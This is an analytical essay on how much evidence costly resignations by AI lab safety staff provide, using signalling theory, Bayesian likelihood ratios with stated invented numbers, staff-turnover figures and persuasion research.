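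In Fearon's mathematical model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying hands, although it makes war more likely. Tying hands appeals to an honest sender, who loses little or nothing by doing what they said. Fearon acknowledged that the logic that prevents bluffing in the model does not apply in every real case.

The parallel with resignations is imperfect because Fearon's audience punishes a leader for backing down, not for being mistaken. Coxon ties his hands by publicly leaving the industry, since he would look ridiculous if he then took a job at a third lab. That makes it more believable that he will stay out, but not that he is right about AI.

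People who resign risk being proved wrong only if they make a claim that can be checked, as Robinson did about his colleagues' backgrounds. Coxon's best-known sentence doesn't qualify, because he wrote only that people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, which may be true even if it doesn't happen. He took more of a risk when he described escape from human control as the default within a couple of years, but he added that people could prevent it, so if it doesn't happen, he can say they prevented it.

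A departing employee who wanted to stake more could promise to pay $500,000 to charity if an independent auditor found a particular allegation false. This would cost an honest and accurate person very little but would deter someone making things up. It wouldn't work for a warning about the distant future, because no auditor could check it in time.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argues that Fearon's two categories are half of a larger set. A cost can fall at the time of the signal or later, and it can be fixed or depend on what the sender goes on to do. That gives four combinations, and most of them have a counterpart in the departures from AI labs:

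| | Fixed | Depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| Paid at the time | **Sunk cost:** Coxon's forfeited shares | **Reducible cost:** the equity Kokotajlo expected to lose for the freedom to criticise |
| Paid later | **Installment cost:** lower pay each year outside the labs | **Tied hands:** embarrassment if Coxon returns to a lab |

A reducible cost is one the sender incurs in advance but can offset by following through. Quek's everyday example is packing your bags before threatening to move out after a quarrel. You would have to pack anyway if you left, so having packed makes the threat more believable. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign was similar. The freedom to speak that he expected to pay for was worth much more if he later used it, so his refusal was a good sign that he might have something to say.

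Lower pay outside the labs is an installment cost, and Quek notes that the sender of a signal may stop paying some costs of this kind. An outsider should therefore count only the years that a leaver seems likely to stay away. A public promise never to return, which is a different kind of cost, would make the later installments more credible.

In December 2017, Quek also asked 1,707 American adults to read about a country that had threatened war over territory and sent a signal costing 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat. Sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands made the threat more credible only when the cost was high, while reducible costs did so even when the cost was low.

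If people judge resignations the same way, forfeiting a modest amount may persuade almost nobody, while forfeiting a huge amount gets a great deal of attention. But this finding is about what convinces people, and they could be wrong to be convinced. It also comes from an imaginary territorial dispute, which differs greatly from a resignation. In an earlier experiment that Quek describes, participants acting as senders were more likely to sink costs when they really were resolute, but receivers were equally likely to back down whether or not they saw the signal. So audiences can also ignore a signal that contains real information.

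CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applied the same four categories to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). Its examples concern governments and companies, not individual employees:

| Type of cost | CSET's example from AI |
|---|---|
| Tied hands | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment | Tools that keep account of how data centres use AI chips |
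| Reducible | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender loses something if they back down or fail to keep a promise. This definition fits tied hands well but sunk costs poorly, because the sender bears sunk costs even if they keep every promise. Fearon's distinction between the two is clearer, and it matters here because nearly all public discussion of resignations has been about sunk costs.

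The CSET examples are most useful for showing how a lab's promises relate to its employees' departures. OpenAI publicly tied its hands when it promised 20% of its computing power to Leike's team. But breaking a promise damages a company's reputation only if somebody finds out. Leike's complaint, and the anonymous colleagues who backed it up, gave the public a way to hold OpenAI to the pledge. Former employees who can speak freely therefore make a lab's commitments more credible, which gives an honest lab a reason to want them free to speak.

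These categories sort costs by when they fall and what they depend on, but they don't settle who would have accepted them. A terrified researcher might accept a sunk cost of $1.4 million, and so might one who thinks the shares are about to crash.

### When leaving becomes general advice

On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an open letter to researchers titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He wrote that safety work inside the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He concluded that no company was prepared to build AI safely, and neither was the United States or China.

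Bengio said he wasn't judging people who stayed. He accepted that they have real reasons to stay, above all access to far more information and resources than the public has. But he asked them to reflect honestly on whether they wanted to be part of the effort, and described how he had once played down the risks himself so he could continue work he loved. He also quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable.

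Bengio's argument may well be right. But someone who follows his advice is acting on a judgement about all the leading companies, so their resignation is weaker evidence about the one they worked for. If a careful lab and a careless lab each lost five safety researchers because of the letter, outsiders could infer that Bengio was persuasive, but not which lab was careless.

The letter could also lower the cost of leaving. Bengio leads LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, but that it and similar groups lacked time and "people like you". If well-funded nonprofits cut the pay gap in the earlier example from $300,000 to $150,000 a year, the researcher's net cost of leaving falls from $2.3 million to $1.85 million. She would also arrive with the approval of one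 of the most respected people in her field. Bengio has an interest in her decision because his organisation needs staff, but that doesn't count much against an argument he makes openly.

Everyone in the table had left before the letter appeared, and Robinson's essay had come out five days before it, so none of them was responding to it. But some of the critics already shared part of the letter's outlook. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) quotes Robinson's complaint that AI firms in general aren't being "nearly careful enough".

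Departures had also begun to influence one another. Joe Benton had already left Anthropic's safety team when Coxon resigned, but says Coxon's announcement was the reason for writing about the decision that week and in more detail. Benton added that Anthropic hadn't had an incident as severe as the Hugging Face break-in, but thought this was partly luck. Counting the two departures as separate verdicts on Anthropic would overstate the evidence. Benton decided to leave independently, but Coxon's announcement prompted the timing of the public account, and Benton's argument was explicitly about every company.

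Exits from one lab can still be evidence of problems there even when researchers are advised to leave labs in general, because they may follow that advice more readily where they have seen something alarming. Outsiders could compare how many safety staff leave each lab, but they would have to allow for the size of each team, what rivals were paying, and how easily staff could sell their shares.

The letter may eventually make some departures more informative. A safety researcher who reads Bengio's argument, decides to stay, and then resigns a year later has already considered and rejected the general case against working at a frontier lab. She may have changed her mind or received a better offer. But if she takes a pay cut to leave and can describe something specific that happened at the lab after she decided to stay, a general fear of AI is a less likely explanation for her exit than it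 would have been in 2026.

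## How much a costly resignation should change an outsider's estimate

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab has a serious internal problem. If it does, any given employee has a 30% chance of coming to believe so. If it doesn't, the chance is 10%, because people at sound labs sometimes misread what they see. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The outsider can't see whether employees believe the lab has internal problems, only whether someone resigns and accuses it. In this example, when doing so requires little sacrifice, 50% of employees who believe there are problems do it, and so do 10% of those who don't, who may have a grudge or want attention. When it requires a large sacrifice, the figures fall to 10% and 0.1%.

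| | Accusing is cheap | Accusing is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an employee of a faulty lab resigns and accuses | 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22% | 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 0.1% = 3.07% |
| Chance that an employee of a sound lab does | 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 10% = 14% | 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 1.09% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.57 | 2.82 |
| Outsider's new credence | 28% | 41% |

Requiring a larger sacrifice helps because it deters people who don't believe their own accusations. At the sound lab, they make 9 of every 14 accusations when the sacrifice is small, but only about one in 12 when it is large.

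If resigning required so large a sacrifice that only people who believed their own accusations would do it, the likelihood ratio would be 30% divided by 10%, or 3, and the outsider's credence would reach 43%. An even larger sacrifice could not raise it further, because the remaining accusers at the sound lab would be sincere but mistaken.

### Why a bigger sacrifice soon stops helping

The likelihood ratio depends on how many times more likely a believer is than a non-believer to resign and accuse. If we call that number *r*, and the chances of belief at a faulty and a sound lab *b* and *c*, then:

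likelihood ratio = (*br* + 1 − *b*) / (*cr* + 1 − *c*)

With *b* at 30% and *c* at 10%, the result changes with *r* as follows:

| *r* | Chance that the accuser is sincere | Likelihood ratio | Credence in a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 1 | 20% |
| 5 (cheap) | 45% | 1.57 | 28% |
| 20 | 77% | 2.31 | 37% |
| 100 (expensive) | 94% | 2.82 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 2.98 | 43% |

Once the outsider is 94% sure that the accuser is sincere, a larger sacrifice can't remove much more doubt. Making the act another ten times more selective raises the credence by less than two percentage points.

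A cost that deters believers and non-believers in equal proportion doesn't make an accusation stronger evidence. If a hiring slump made everyone at the lab a tenth as likely to quit, 5% of believers and 1% of non-believers would resign and accuse. The chance of such a resignation would be 2.2% at the faulty lab and 1.4% at the sound one. Accusations would be a tenth as common, but the likelihood ratio would still be 1.57.

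The ratio could exceed the ceiling of 3 if belief comes in degrees and the sacrifice involved in resigning selects for the people who are most certain. Suppose the 30% who believe there is a problem at the faulty lab consist of 10% who are certain and 20% who only suspect it, and the 10% at the sound lab consist of 1% and 9%. If only certain people resign, the ratio is 10 and the credence rises to 71%. But certainty can come from temperament as well as evidence. If 5% at the sound lab are certain and 5% suspect a problem, the ratio is only 2, lower than the 3 it would be if every believer resigned.

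How the person became certain therefore matters. An employee who was relaxed about the lab for two years and changed her mind after seeing a particular test result probably belongs in the first version of the example, while someone who has been equally certain about three previous employers probably belongs in the second. The prospect of losing a fortune may also make people check their facts before they leave, which would reduce honest mistakes.

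### Access and expertise

The ceiling moves a great deal if we change the 30% and the 10%, which describe how well an employee's beliefs track the truth:

| Employee | Believes in a problem at a faulty lab | Believes in one at a sound lab | Credence if accusing is cheap | Credence if it is expensive | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works far from the problem | 12% | 10% | 21% | 23% | 23% |
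| Easily alarmed | 60% | 40% | 25% | 27% | 27% |
| Original example | 30% | 10% | 28% | 41% | 43% |
| Works close to the problem | 60% | 10% | 38% | 58% | 60% |
| Works close to it and rarely errs | 60% | 2% | 44% | 84% | 88% |

The resignation of an employee who works far from the problem should barely change the outsider's estimate, even if the employee gives up everything. The easily alarmed employee notices real problems twice as often as the employee in the original example, but also sees problems at four in ten sound labs, so the accusation is less informative.

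The last row uses the accuracy suggested earlier for someone in David Robinson's old job, and it is where the cost of resigning matters most. Someone in that position so rarely makes an honest mistake that nearly all the false accusations would come from people who don't believe what they say, and a high cost deters those people. So cost is most useful as a test of sincerity when the speaker was in a good position to know the truth.

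Outsiders can learn something about a person's access from their job title and length of service. It is harder to judge how often the person raises false alarms, but it helps to know whether their earlier complaints held up and whether they have ever looked into a worry and dropped it.

### One resignation out of how many?

So far we have assumed that the outsider is watching one employee chosen in advance. In reality, people hear about whichever employee resigns, and a lab with more staff is more likely to have someone resign.

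Suppose a lab has 100 employees who decide independently whether to resign in protest. Each has a 3% chance of resigning if the lab has a problem and a 1% chance if it doesn't, which is roughly the expensive case above. The chance that at least one resigns is then 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 95.2%, if there is a problem and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%, if there isn't. The ratio is 1.5, half the ratio for a single employee chosen in advance.

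An outsider who knows the exact number of resignations can do better:

| What the outsider knows | Likelihood ratio | New credence |
|---|---|---|
| At least one protest resignation | 1.50 | 27% |
| None | 0.13 | 3% |
| Exactly one | 0.40 | 9% |
| Exactly two | 1.22 | 23% |
| Exactly three | 3.73 | 48% |
| Exactly four | 11.4 | 74% |

Learning of exactly one protest lowers the outsider's credence that the lab is faulty from 20% to 9%. The faulty lab would produce three protests on average and the sound lab one, so a single protest is much more likely at the sound lab. The other 99 people had the same chance to resign and didn't, which is evidence that the lab is sound.

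This result depends on the size of the lab. At a lab with 20 employees, there would be 0.6 protests on average if the lab were faulty and 0.2 if it were sound. Exactly one protest would then be about twice as likely at a faulty lab as at a sound one, which would raise the credence to 34%. At these rates, a single protest lowers the credence only if the lab has more than about 55 people.

These rates are too high for a large company. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, so a 1% rate would mean over 50 protest resignations even if nothing were wrong. The true rates must be far lower, but nobody has measured them. Suppose they were 0.03% at a lab with serious problems and 0.01% at one without. The expected number of protests at a lab with 5,000 staff would then be 1.5 or 0.5, and seeing exactly one would leave the outsider's credence almost unchanged, at about 22%. Whether a single protest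 at a big lab should raise or lower the outsider's estimate therefore depends on the true rates.

### Exits that go uncounted

An exact count is only useful if it includes everyone who resigned in protest. Some people say nothing, and reporters ignore others because they aren't senior or quotable. Gag terms, like those OpenAI used until 2024, remove more from the count. Their effect depends on which labs use them:

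| Protest resignations that become public | Credence after exactly one | Credence after none |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 9% | 3% |
| One in five, at faulty and sound labs alike | 34% | 14% |
| One in five at faulty labs, all of them at sound labs | 18% | 27% |

In the second row, a lone public protest should raise the outsider's estimate, because several others probably went unheard. If only faulty labs silenced people, as in the third row, silence would be a bad sign, and one former employee complaining freely would even be slightly reassuring. Real labs probably don't divide so neatly, since a well-run company can adopt a harsh contract from its lawyers without much thought.

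Outsiders can also miss a protest resignation when the person waits to explain it. 凤凰网's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026) reports that Shaya Zarkesh, an engineer who had joined Anthropic in October 2024 and built up its research infrastructure team, explained in early December why he had left about three months before. In a letter to his former colleagues, he wrote that he was no longer sure the world was better for Anthropic's existence. An outsider counting protest resignations that October would have missed his.

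Zarkesh's letter also comes closer to describing an internal problem than Jacob Coxon's interviews did. According to 凤凰网, Zarkesh said it was very hard to get approval for decisions that might make Anthropic fall behind, while reasons for relaxing a safety limit were easy to find. He described staff who had once debated whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to keep up with the frontier without speeding it up, and now saw recursive self-improvement as a goal. He also noticed an unspoken expectation that people would think the worst of competitors, especially OpenAI. Outsiders can't easily observe any of this, but Zarkesh was well placed to see it because he led a team and spent nearly two years at the company. His letter is still one person's reading of a culture, and an account of a specific decision that former colleagues could confirm would be stronger evidence.

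Journalists can distort the count in the other direction by presenting several leavers in one article. 虎嗅网's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026) recounts *New York* magazine's interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They left in different years, and their reasons ranged from fear of losing control of AI to opposition to military work. One thought that research on unemployment would go better outside a company. Eight critical accounts together make a strong impression, but the three companies have many thousands of current and former staff, most of whom were never candidates for the article. The interviews are useful for what each person reported, but they can't show how common such departures are.

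### Exits that aren't independent

The calculation also assumed that each employee decides alone. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a revolt at their own companies, and people in a shared campaign influence one another. Zarkesh left around the same time as Coxon, though that could easily be a coincidence.

If four people resign from the 100-person lab and each reached the decision alone, the outsider's credence should be 74%. If the last three just followed the first, there was only one independent decision, and the credence should be closer to 9%. Most groups are probably somewhere in between. People who follow a colleague out have usually thought about the colleague's reasons and may have seen supporting evidence, but some will leave out of friendship.

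Even people who never speak to each other can react to the same event. After the Hugging Face break-in, employees at several labs had a new reason to worry, which outsiders also knew about. If three of those employees resigned over it, an outsider who had already taken the break-in into account would learn little from the resignations, except that well-informed people found it alarming.

One resignation can also make others less likely. A worried employee might stay because a colleague has already made the point in public, or because managers responded to the first resignation by fixing something. A single resignation in protest would then be compatible with much wider concern than the simple model allows.

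### What staff-turnover data can supply

It would help to know the base rate at which people leave AI labs for any reason. Several firms estimate this, mostly to track competition for talent. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* says these figures cover people who joined between 2021 and early 2023. Fortune (2025) says they cover people hired over the last two years, which would be a different group.

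On these figures, OpenAI lost about 33 of every 100 recruits within two years and Anthropic lost 20. This difference is a poor basis for judging OpenAI, because protest resignations are so rare that they would hardly affect either number. If a scandal caused ten extra people in a group of 1,000 to quit, OpenAI's losses would rise from 33% to 34%, while the gap between the two companies is 13 percentage points. Differences in pay, management and company age could all produce a gap that large.

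TechRepublic also reports that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. This is more relevant, because these engineers had some knowledge of the lab they left. They may have left because they saw something they disliked at OpenAI, or because Anthropic was growing faster and offered shares with more room to rise.

Another common measure compares arrivals with departures. According to figures from the data firm Zeki, reported in Fortune (2026), Anthropic gained 22 researchers and advanced engineers for each one it lost in 2025, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. SignalFire's figures for engineers, reported by OODAloop, were 2.68 for Anthropic and 2.18 for OpenAI. Anthropic's ratio is nearly four times OpenAI's in Zeki's figures but about 1.2 times in SignalFire's. The two firms probably counted different jobs over different periods,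 and neither set of figures gives an outsider a reliable base rate.

A ratio of arrivals to departures is also a poor measure of how many people want to leave. If two labs of 1,000 people each lose 100 in a year, but one hires 2,200 and the other 200, their ratios are 22 and 2 even though their employees were equally likely to quit. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. More people may be leaving, but slower hiring alone could explain much of the fall.

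Length of service has the same weakness. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median Anthropic employee has worked there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*. A company that had 2,500 staff nine months ago and has 5,000 now would have that median even if nobody had left.

Kedrosky's estimate is more useful for judging what a typical employee knows and stands to lose. After nine months on a single four-year grant with steady vesting, 81% of the shares are still unvested, so an employee who quits gives up most of the grant. But someone who arrived nine months ago has had little time to learn how the company behaves under pressure. A lab that hires rapidly therefore has many employees whose resignations would be costly but not very well informed.

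The most helpful turnover figures may be those showing where people go. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, or 60% in total, according to Fortune. Well-known people make such moves too. In July 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, Axios notes. An outsider should therefore expect people to move steadily from any large lab to its rivals. Leaving the field for a poetry degree is much less common, so it calls for more explanation.

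None of these datasets could supply the likelihood ratio. Estimating it would require counting protest resignations separately, then comparing labs known to have had serious problems with labs known to have been sound, and nobody has a list of sound labs. An independent auditor could provide some of the missing evidence by confidentially interviewing everyone who leaves a safety team and publishing how many mentioned a broken commitment. This would include people who leave without speaking publicly, but some of those interviewed could still be honestly mistaken.

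### How audiences judge speakers who go against their own interest

A costly resignation resembles arguing against one's own interest, which psychologists have studied since the 1960s. In an experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), a criminal argued for stronger law enforcement. Rozenberg Quarterly cites the result as showing that even a criminal can be very persuasive when he has nothing to gain. Petty, Fleming and colleagues explain the effect using the example of a politician addressing environmentalists. Listeners expect him to praise environmental protection to win votes. If he doesn't, they assume that the merits of the case must have outweighed his self-interest.

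*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes how Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) separated two reasons for distrusting a speaker. Participants read about a small town where a company was polluting the river. The company could change its waste disposal drastically and risk financial trouble, or change it slowly and risk ruining the river for good. The researchers wrote the description so that readers would start neutral. A lawyer running for mayor then gave a speech in favour of protecting the environment.

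The researchers varied the lawyer's past and his audience. Some participants learned that he used to be connected with industry, and others with environmental groups. Some learned that he was speaking to the company's workers, and others to environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism.

| What listeners suspected | When the speech fitted the suspicion | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|
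| *Knowledge bias*: his background has distorted his view of the facts | He had worked with environmentalists | Sincere, but probably biased, and less persuasive |
| *Reporting bias*: he is saying what his audience wants to hear | He was speaking to environmentalists | Insincere and unpersuasive |

When the speech went against either expectation, listeners found it more convincing.

The two suspicions correspond closely to the two parts of the model. A costly resignation can remove the suspicion of reporting bias, which is a doubt about sincerity, but not the suspicion of knowledge bias, which is a doubt about accuracy. Encouragingly, participants kept the two apart and were willing to call a speaker honest without being persuaded. Readers of a resignation letter could do the same with a safety researcher who was frightened of AI long before joining the lab.

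But the experiments mostly show which way people change their views, not whether they change them by the right amount. Wood's explanation also relies on an assumption that fits the mayoral candidate better than it fits someone leaving an AI lab. When a speaker argues against the position that his background and audience both favor, listeners conclude that the facts must have persuaded him, because nothing else seems to explain it. A resignation usually has other possible explanations, including a better job, exhaustion, a wish for attention and an honest mistake. A reader who overlooks the possibility of an honest mistake might go from being 94% sure that an accuser is sincere to being 94% sure that the lab is at fault, when the expensive case in the model supports only 41%.

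The effect is also not fully reliable. Wood noted that experimenters didn't always find it, possibly because some failed to create the expectation that the speaker was supposed to violate. In later research, reluctant witnesses were more persuasive than biased ones but no more persuasive than objective ones. If that applies here, a neutral auditor who sacrificed nothing could convince the public as well as an employee who gave up a fortune.

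Wood also suspected that listeners would resist a position far from their own, whoever held it, and would look for a bias to explain it. The reaction to Coxon fits this. People who found it absurd that AI might kill everyone by 2030 had to explain why he would give up money to say so, and some decided it was marketing. Initial doubt about an extreme claim is reasonable, but it doesn't justify inventing a motive that the facts don't support.

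### Kokotajlo and Coxon

Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement was costly, so there is little doubt that he was sincere. How much an outsider should change their estimate then depends on what he could have known, which varies between his claims.

After two years at the company and direct contact with Sam Altman, he was reasonably well placed to judge whether OpenAI's leaders were changing course as he thought they should, though people with the same access could disagree about what counted as responsible. He knew about the Bing tests in India partly from others, so an outsider should change their estimate less because of that account than because of something he had seen himself. If someone produced the safety board's records, the outsider should change it much more.

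Coxon's sincerity is hardly in doubt either. But the model is about an employee who resigns and alleges an internal problem, and Coxon said in September that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. An outsider who thought misconduct at Anthropic was more likely just because he gave up shares would be using that sacrifice to support a claim he hadn't made.

The resignation gives more support to his claim about the technology. He worked on pretraining, so he knew more than nearly anyone outside the labs about what the next models might be able to do. 虎嗅网 recounts that the work had at first felt to him like any other mathematical research, but that by the time he left he thought he might be truly frightened of the models his colleagues were about to train or, if not those, the generation after. But he had no special knowledge of whether such models would escape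 human control, which even specialists in that question can't settle.

Coxon was also one of several thousand people at Anthropic, and the public heard of him because he left so dramatically. Zarkesh's letter attracted far less attention than Coxon's resignation, but it probably deserves more from anyone asking whether the company has an internal problem. Zarkesh had been there almost six times as long as Coxon, and he described how the company made decisions.
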